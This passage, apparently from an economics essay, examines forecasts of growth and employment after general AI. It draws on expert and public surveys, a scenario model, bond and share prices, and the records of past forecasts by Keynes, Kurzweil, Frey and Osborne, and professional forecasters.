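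The probability that people assign to an outcome they know nothing about depends on how they interpret knowing nothing. Suppose two people know only that growth after general AI could be anywhere from 0.3 to 30 percent a year. The first considers every rate in that range equally likely, which gives growth above 20 percent a chance of about one third and growth below 3 percent a chance of 9 percent. The second thinks in terms of doublings, and considers a rate between 0.3 and 0.6 percent as likely as one between 15 and 30 percent. This gives growth above 20 percent a chance of only 9 percent and growth below 3 percent a chance of 50 percent.

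Not knowing the effects of general AI is therefore no evidence that explosive growth is likely, but it is a reason not to be nearly certain either way. Someone who says the effects cannot be forecast but plans only for 2 percent growth is still making a forecast, as is someone who calls the future unknowable but names the decade of the singularity. Nor can we rule out disappointing outcomes, including growth well below 2 percent, which both sides discuss less.

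### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, a group of economists published a short statement calling for action while admitting how little they know. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had close to 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

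The statement says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. It gives no probability, growth rate or date for the transformation.

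The organisers were more open about their ignorance in the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Cunningham said that "we are driving in the fog" and that it is extraordinarily hard to predict what will happen next. Brynjolfsson said AI's abilities are advancing far faster than economists' understanding of what they imply. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate and signatory, said the size and timing of the effects were very uncertain.

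The signatures show that many prominent economists now consider an enormous change possible, but not that economists agree on how likely it is. Daron Acemoglu signed, although his estimate of AI's effect over a decade is among the lowest. Axios notes that the organisers won broad support by keeping the text short and vague. Some signatories work for AI companies, which benefit if people believe their products will transform the economy. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Lichtenberg reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

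John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Korinek, by contrast, argues in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, that AI may give them only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

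Cochrane's objection is strong against policies that work only if a particular forecast is right, such as choosing now the kinds of AI that companies should build. It is much weaker against collecting better data, or against measures that take effect only if they are needed. Imas discussed one such measure with Patel, a negative income tax, which tops up the income of anyone who earns too little. Payments would rise automatically if AI destroyed many jobs, and the extra cost would be small if it did not. Legislators would still have to decide how generous to make the tax, but they would not first have to agree on how AI will affect employment.

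## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

The economists who signed "We Must Act Now" gave no odds on the transformation they warned of, but surveys have collected probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed one with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities from October 2025 to February 2026. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

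Respondents first gave odds on three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it now:

- **Slow progress.** AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
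- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the middle one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. A quarter of them put rapid progress at 7 percent or less, and another quarter at 20 percent or more. They differed more on slow progress, the slowest scenario offered, where the middle half of answers ran from 17 to 60 percent. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so part of the slow scenario seems to have come true about four years early.

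Respondents then forecast economic growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives median forecasts of annual US growth in the five years before 2050. Each range in the last column runs from the median forecast of the 10th percentile to the median forecast of the 90th.

| Group | Growth, everything considered | Growth if progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
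|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| Public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 percent |

None of the groups expects anything close to explosive growth, even if AI and robots outperform people at most tasks. But annual growth of 3.5 percent would be unusual. The last ten-year period in which the United States grew faster was 1992 to 2001. Growth at 3.5 percent would also make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth at 2.5 percent would.

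Economists also expect 2.5 percent growth for the years up to 2030, which is higher than eight of nine forecasts by governments, banks and other institutions. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0 percent growth with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. They give 61 percent odds to moderate or rapid progress, and the average of the three forecasts, weighted by the odds, is 2.5 percent. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by less than one percentage point.

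Economists expect larger changes in employment and in the distribution of wealth and income. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now. With slow progress the figure would be about 59 percent, so Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. With rapid progress, the unemployment rate would reach only 6 percent, because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of wealth, a share last seen in 1939, up from 71 percent in 2023. Labour's share of income would fall from 55 to 45 percent, but the median household would still be richer than today.

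### Why they expect so little growth

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others pointed to an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and chip factories. Some thought that very capable AI could reduce growth by causing social unrest or leading many people to leave the workforce.

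The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of them also doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure. They wondered whether it would include production in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

The growth models differ for these same reasons, so the survey adds no new argument for either side. It does show how common each view is, though the sample limits how well it does so. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists the organisers had tried to recruit. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, which made little difference.

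More seriously, the survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled forecasts towards the past. The sample also included few people who expect explosive growth. One superforecaster who took part, who blogs at Bayesian Investor and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, wrote in *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* that he was "shocked" by how far the other answers were from his own.

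### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Growth forecasts can differ because forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how the same AI would affect the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025, in a passage the Forecasting Research Institute quotes, that the first disagreement matters more.

The published forecasts he has collected support this. They include estimates by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Goldman Sachs, and the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

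| Forecast | Growth added per year | What AI does in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | Affects 10 to 15 percent of GDP within two decades |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 points | Does about 5 percent of tasks within five years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
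| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 points | Makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | Total growth of 18 percent | Does every task within twenty years |
| Epoch AI | Total growth of 30 percent | Does most tasks within two decades |

The more work a forecast assumes AI will do, the higher it generally is. The low forecasts also share assumptions. As Cunningham's notes show, Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with 20 percent of tasks, that automation would be profitable in 23 percent of those, and that it would save 27 percent of labour costs. The IMF uses nearly the same three numbers, Penn Wharton uses the 23 percent, and the Bank of America estimate in the last section multiplies all three. These forecasts are therefore closer to one forecast repeated than to several independent ones, and they are all too low if the 23 percent is out of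 date.

Cunningham's own experience also fits his claim. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), a draft, he admits that in two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that "things would go bananas".

Karger and colleagues' survey led them to the opposite conclusion. They divided the variance of economists' forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. To do this, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one.

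| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Labour participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the result in a given scenario | 79 percent | 57 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about the result in a given scenario | 16 percent | 40 percent |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent | 0.2 percent |

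Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty each economist reports. In the part that comes from disagreement between economists, differing views about the effects of a given AI account for about fifty times as much variance as differing views about how likely that AI is.

The ratio is easier to understand in percentage points of growth. The results imply that economists' odds on rapid progress typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and that they expect rapid progress to raise growth by about 1 point. Their disagreement about the odds therefore changes expected growth by less than 0.1 points (0.08 × 1). Their estimates of growth within a scenario typically differ from the average by 0.6 points. The ratio compares the squares of these two numbers, which makes it much larger than the ratio of the numbers themselves.

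The calculation also shows why both claims can be right. If respondents thought rapid progress would bring 30 percent growth, the same 8-point difference in the odds would change expected growth by more than 2 points, and disagreement about AI would matter most. It matters little in the survey because nearly all the economists think even very capable AI would change growth only slightly. People who expect explosive growth reject that view, which is a disagreement about economics. Cunningham is right about why published forecasts differ, but agreement about future AI would not be enough to make forecasters agree about growth.

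Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to economics may be about AI. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides disagreement about which is more likely, though by a rough calculation this accounts for only about a tenth of the 16 percent. The problem is larger for the 2050 forecasts because the scenarios end in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. Respondents may also have imagined weaker AI than the rapid scenario describes. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from the scenario mostly assumed better cognitive AI and slower robots than it did.

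In February 2026 the institute put the same scenarios to another panel, which thought rapid progress more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts. This supports Karger and colleagues' findings, at least for the kind of expert who joins such panels. One speaker on an Epoch AI podcast predicted that economists would call it insane to say growth could reach 10 percent a year by 2035, while AI researchers would think that figure insanely low.

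### One model, three scenarios

Charles Jones, who expects bottlenecks to slow growth, and Anton Korinek, who has done much of the work on how growth could explode, have since built a model together. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, trace the effects of AI up to 2030. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of American workers. To a first approximation, total factor productivity rises by:

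0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the fraction of the economy's labour tasks that AI can affect, d is the fraction of that work for which people use AI, and a is the log productivity gain where they use it. With m at 0.3, d at 0.4 and a at 0.45, the overall gain is about 3 percent.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks AI can affect (m) | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
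| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
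| Unemployment rate | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds roughly another 5.5 percent to output. Unemployment lowers output by about half a percentage point.

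The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario would not last, because it comes from a large one-off gain that arrives within a few years. The model still has weak links, since the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and physical work is not automated. The scenario is therefore compatible with Jones's earlier argument. Bottlenecks limit how much the economy gains from cognitive AI, but most of that gain could still come quickly.

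In the extreme scenario, almost all of the extra income would go to owners of capital. Labour's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so total pay stays about the same. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI and almost 18 percent of them are unemployed, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore the cognitive workers' lost income.

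How workers fare depends heavily on two poorly known numbers. The first is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9 percent lower than without AI if investors supply little more capital, and 30 percent higher if they supply as much as firms want at an unchanged return. The second is how fast wages adjust. If they adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but few would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, these workers' pay would fall little, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

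### Why research adds so little in the model

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so when AI makes the economy about a third larger, the research budget also grows by about a third. Ideas get harder to find, and at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, that much extra funding would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the gain would take decades.

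New ideas in the model also don't improve AI. The assumed values of m and a already include whatever AI research contributes to better AI. Korinek also co-developed the network model, in which research feeds back into automation and growth can explode. The two results are compatible because the newer model leaves out that feedback. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, so it should not count as evidence that automated research would matter little.

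### What the public's answers imply

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then ran each person's answers through the model instead of asking respondents for growth forecasts.

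About a quarter of adults thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, though 40 percent said AI would never make one. The median answers imply that GDP will be 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the implied gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and those who could may have known more about AI than the rest.

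The same answers imply that the economy would be growing 5.3 percent a year by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, their median answer was 2.4 percent. The surveys used different people and took place more than five months apart, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either people do not work out what their own expectations about AI imply, or the model leaves out delays that they sense. Economists also forecast growth directly, so they too could be failing to work out what their expectations imply.

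The economists' forecasts do make sense if they think of AI as a tool that spreads gradually. With rapid progress, the median economist expects AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. If AI doubled productivity in those hours, the formula above would give a gain of about 26 percent by 2050 (0.6 × 0.62 × 0.69), or 1 percentage point a year, which matches the extra growth they expect from rapid progress. The forecast is harder to defend for AI that surpasses people at most tasks, because firms could then add machines without adding people.

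Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that they are not predictions. They chose the values for 2030 to cover the range of published views. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and hardly differ before 2028, so current data cannot rule any of them out. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why two forecasts differ than for choosing between them. They built it for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, and used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to estimate how much work AI already affects.

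### When experts expect general AI

Forecasts of growth in 2050 depend partly on when AI becomes able to do nearly all cognitive work. Another Forecasting Research Institute panel, polled in April and May 2026, estimated when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). In an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, including physical ones.

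Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch AI model that produces 30 percent growth, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He also gave a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, AI would improve so quickly that it became better than any human expert. His date for full automation is only ten years before the panel's, but it covers all work, while the panel considered only occupations that are mainly non-physical.

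If the panel is right, most growth forecasts for the 2030s describe an economy without general AI, and it is sensible to expect near-normal growth that decade. But dates like the panel's can become outdated quickly. A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, within five years. AI helped find a proof in November 2026, about six months after the panel gave its dates.

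### What interest rates would show

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high if investors expected general AI soon, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today. They would rather spend now, or borrow against their future income, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract savings. People who think they may not survive also have less reason to save. A standard formula combines the two effects:

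real interest rate = impatience + v × growth + yearly chance of catastrophe

Growth here means growth in consumption per person, and v is the percentage by which an extra dollar becomes less useful to people when their consumption rises 1 percent. If v is 1 and impatience adds 1 percentage point, the interest rate would be 3 percent with 2 percent growth and 31 percent with 30 percent growth. With 2 percent growth and a 10 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the rate would be 13 percent.

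In 2025, thirty-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid about 2.5 percent, far below that level. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth, which supports the first half of the theory. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within thirty years.

This is good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but much weaker evidence about whether they give it a smaller chance. Suppose a bond makes one payment in thirty years, and growth is 2 percent a year with some chance of jumping to 30 percent after ten years. If growth jumps, people will be more than 200 times richer when the bond pays out, and the money will be worth almost nothing to them. A buyer who gives this a 10 percent chance would pay about 10 percent less for the bond, which is a small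 increase in the interest rate when spread over thirty years. The chance of a catastrophe within the thirty years has nearly the same effect, because the payment would then be worth nothing.

| Chance that investors give it | Rise in the rate if they expect explosive growth | Rise in the rate if they expect catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |
| 50 percent | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
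| 90 percent | 7.4 points | 7.7 points |

Government borrowing and central bank policy often move long-term interest rates by more than a third of a point, so nobody could detect a 10 percent chance of explosive growth in them. Rates are therefore compatible with the economists' 14 percent odds on rapid progress, even if investors expected rapid progress to cause explosive growth. But they are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth is more likely than not.

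*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines changes in US bond yields, rather than their level, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In standard theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. But a release changes prices only if it differs from what investors expected, so an impressive model could still disappoint them. There were also few such releases, and other news affected yields in the same weeks.

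### What share prices would show

Share prices are an even less direct guide to growth. Faster growth means higher future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. The price of a share that pays a growing dividend is:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (interest rate − dividend growth)

If the interest rate is 4 percent and dividends grow 2 percent a year, a share that pays a $1 dividend is worth $50. If growth rises to 10 percent and the interest rate to 12 percent, the share is still worth $50. In the interest-rate formula, faster growth leaves the share price unchanged when v is 1 and lowers it when v is above 1.

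Share prices are better at showing which companies investors expect to gain. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI can do. After ChatGPT came out, shares in the more exposed companies returned 0.4 percentage points a day more than the others. Investors apparently expected these companies to save on labour or sell more, and to keep some of the gain. By 2026 investors had marked down the shares of many software companies because they expected AI to help those companies' competitors and customers. Neither reaction shows what investors expect for the whole economy, since one company's gain can be another's loss and the largest gains could go to companies that do not exist yet.

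### Why markets may be wrong

An investor who is sure that rates will rise can profit by selling long-term bonds now and buying them back later at a lower price. Such trades should push rates towards the right level, but they are risky. Someone who expects explosive growth in fifteen years might have to wait ten for other investors to agree, and could lose everything if rates fell first. Few funds can hold a losing position that long. The reward is also unattractive to investors who expect AI to cause a catastrophe or make nearly everything cheap, because profits would be useless in the first case and matter much less in the second.

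The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but many people might expect AI to take their jobs and save more as a result, which lowers interest rates. If enough people feared for their wages, rates could stay low even if investors expected very fast growth. The model by Korinek and colleagues illustrates how uncertain the link between growth and interest rates is. In their extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent despite 15 percent growth, because the model leaves out how people decide between spending and saving. Korinek and colleagues note that including this decision could raise the return substantially.

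Finally, bond investors have little special knowledge of AI, and most rely on the same official forecasts and historical data as economists. Cunningham says he failed to take general AI literally. If other economists have made the same mistake, bond prices probably reflect it too.

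## How earlier predictions of economic change turned out

Surveys and bond prices show what people expect, but not how reliable those expectations are. One way to judge that is to check earlier forecasts whose dates have passed or nearly passed.

### Keynes's hundred years

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. The Great Depression had just begun and many people thought growth was over, but Keynes based his forecast on long-run compound growth. He supposed that capital might increase by 2 percent a year, which would multiply it about sevenfold in a century, and he put the improvement in technical efficiency at more than 1 percent a year.

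A rise of four to eight times means growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. That was a bold forecast, because Keynes reckoned that living standards had quadrupled over the previous two centuries or so, which is about 0.7 percent a year. He was right, because at 1.9 percent a year, the rate that Müller and colleagues found for rich countries since 1900, income per person is now about six times its 1930 level. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but growth continued despite a world war that began in 1939 and a quadrupling of the world's population.

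Keynes also suggested that people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. A full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week. People could have afforded the shorter week, since someone who earns six times the 1930 income in 40 hours would earn more than twice that income in 15.

Keynes expected people to choose leisure because he thought they would soon satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel regardless of what others have, and then turn their energy to things other than earning money. He accepted that there might be no limit to relative needs, which people feel only if meeting such needs lifts them above others.

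Relative needs explain part of his mistake. A family that cuts its working hours falls behind others bidding for the same houses, as with the positional goods discussed earlier. The list of absolute needs also grew. Nobody in 1930 could buy a hip replacement or a mobile phone, and people don't want these mainly to outdo their neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* offers a third explanation, that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. This may explain why ordinary workers did not cut their hours, but not why so many well-off people kept working full-time.

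Keynes thought the rich of his own day had mostly failed to use their leisure well, but he set this evidence aside and felt sure that everyone else would do better with a little more experience. Unlike his forecast of output, which he based on measured growth rates, his forecast of working hours relied on a hope about how people would behave.

### Kurzweil's computers and Kurzweil's GDP

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books influenced several founders of AI companies, predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level in 2029. According to Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second and worked out when computers that powerful would be cheap. The date is still three years away, but it no longer looks eccentric. In January 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus put "strong AGI" at 2033, as FAI's *Kurzweilomics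 Revisited* (2026) reports. (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.)

Kurzweil's economic forecast did much worse. In January 2001 he wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, and that long-run growth would keep accelerating. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic. At 3.5 percent a year, the economy would now be about a third larger than it is. He also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but the worst one since the 1930s began about seven years later.

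In 2024 Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He attributed this to GDP leaving out most of the value of free products, as discussed earlier. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. But his own figures are too small to account for the forecast's shortfall of about a third. He valued all the time Americans spend on social media at a little over $1 trillion a year, which was about 5 percent of GDP at the time.

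The economist Arnold Kling proposed a similar test in the mid-2000s. He wrote that the United States could easily pay for its pension and healthcare promises if output per person in 2025 were more than five times its level then. That would have taken growth of more than 8 percent a year, and output per person has not doubled. Kling presented this outcome as one of four possible futures, so unlike Kurzweil, he did not make a failed forecast.

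### Forty-seven percent of jobs

The best-known forecast about automation, which many people misread, is the estimate in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether each of 70 occupations was fully automatable. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating these judgments to nine features of a job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent accounted for 47 percent of jobs. The model reproduced the original judgments well, which showed that they were consistent but not that they were correct.

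In their 2013 study, Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, leaving out new occupations and any extra demand from lower prices. In *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction", but it did contain a loose one. They had written that computers would likely replace most transport workers and the bulk of office staff in a first wave, and had given a rough period of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs until about 2033.

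Mass job loss has not followed so far. *Oops* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, counts 16 million more US jobs than in 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk list, grew 16.4 percent by the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest occupation on the list, fell 8.9 percent. Across all occupations, the correlation between the risk score and job losses was 0.26, so the score accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in job losses.

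The ranking of occupations by risk still had some predictive value. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* finds that jobs in high-risk occupations grew 6 percent across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, against 18 percent in low-risk ones. The study uses a stricter measure of risk, which puts only 14 percent of jobs in the average country and 10 percent in the United States at high risk. Every country gained jobs overall, and the OECD found that countries with more jobs at risk did not gain fewer jobs than the others.

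Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, checked Frey and Osborne's scores against US data for 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. The number of telemarketers halved. But the averages count every occupation equally, and one small high-risk occupation, modelling, grew 131 percent. Excluding it, employment in high-risk occupations also fell by an average of about 6 percent. The sample was also limited to 70 occupations, chosen because Microsoft's Copilot could help with them either a great deal or hardly at all.

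Some of these losses probably have older causes. Michael Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, studied the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as threatened. He found little sign that these occupations were losing jobs faster than before the recent advances in AI.

Frey and Osborne made a different mistake about the jobs they considered safe. They expected creative and social work to resist automation for a decade or two, so they gave journalists, software engineers and art directors low scores for automation risk. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. They still suggested that language models might be close to their limit, and doubted that bigger models would change creative work much. By 2026, Broady and colleagues report, Spotify had announced that most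 of its developers no longer needed to write code themselves, only to review what AI had written.

Erdil thinks such mistakes come from assuming that future AI will do the same things as present AI, only better. Frey and Osborne had asked whether people could specify a job's tasks well enough for a computer, but language models learned to write and program without anyone specifying how. Erdil also cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil prefers to start from what the human brain needs to learn a task and ask when computers will have as much. This is close to Kurzweil's method. It may well be better for predicting what AI will be able to do, but Kurzweil's experience suggests that it does not help predict GDP.

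The jobs that now look most exposed to AI have not shrunk much either. Broady and colleagues found that employment in the 38 occupations where Copilot helps most, which include writing, programming and sales, rose 4 percent between 2019 and 2024. The data end before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own.

### Recessions, booms and the 1990s

Professional economic forecasters publish predictions every month, so they have a long record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers average private forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years. In April of the year before, forecasters had predicted only 5 of these recessions, along with 8 that did not happen.

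| | Output fell | Output did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters expected a fall | 5 | 8 |
| Forecasters expected no fall | 148 | 1,145 |

Forecasters were right about the direction in 1,150 cases, or 88 percent. Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153. By October of the recession year, forecasters had recognised 118 of the 153 recessions. Official forecasters did no better. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Andrew Brigden, who says that since 1988 the International Monetary Fund has not forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

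Forecasters miss booms as well. An and colleagues define a boom as a year in which growth is more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Even in December of such a year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters may rely on models that always return to normal growth, or they may be slow to accept surprising news. These errors suggest that neither pessimism nor optimism is the main problem.

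The US productivity boom of the 1990s is the closest parallel to the AI case. Labour productivity had grown about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, despite two decades of spending on computers, and in the mid-1990s most forecasters expected roughly that rate to continue. From 1995 productivity grew nearly twice as fast for about ten years, and economists later attributed much of the increase to computers. Forecasters raised their long-run estimates only towards the end of the 1990s. Kurzweil made the opposite mistake in 2001 by taking the fast growth of those years as the start of an acceleration.

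### Long horizons and forecasts of AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political and economic experts over about two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. The decline varies by subject. In a later study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead, specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Quantities that change slowly are easier to forecast over long periods, which helps explain how Keynes could be right about income over a century.

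AI has changed quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about risks to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI achieved results on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 percent and experts in the field 24.6 percent. The largest surprise was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

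The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated by a factor of at least thirty how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. So they did not consistently underestimate new technology, and adjusting every expert forecast toward faster progress would have made the climate forecasts worse.

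People closer to AI have been better at predicting how it would perform on tests of its abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
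| Real software problems fixed | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Professional hacking challenges solved | 62 percent | 82 percent |
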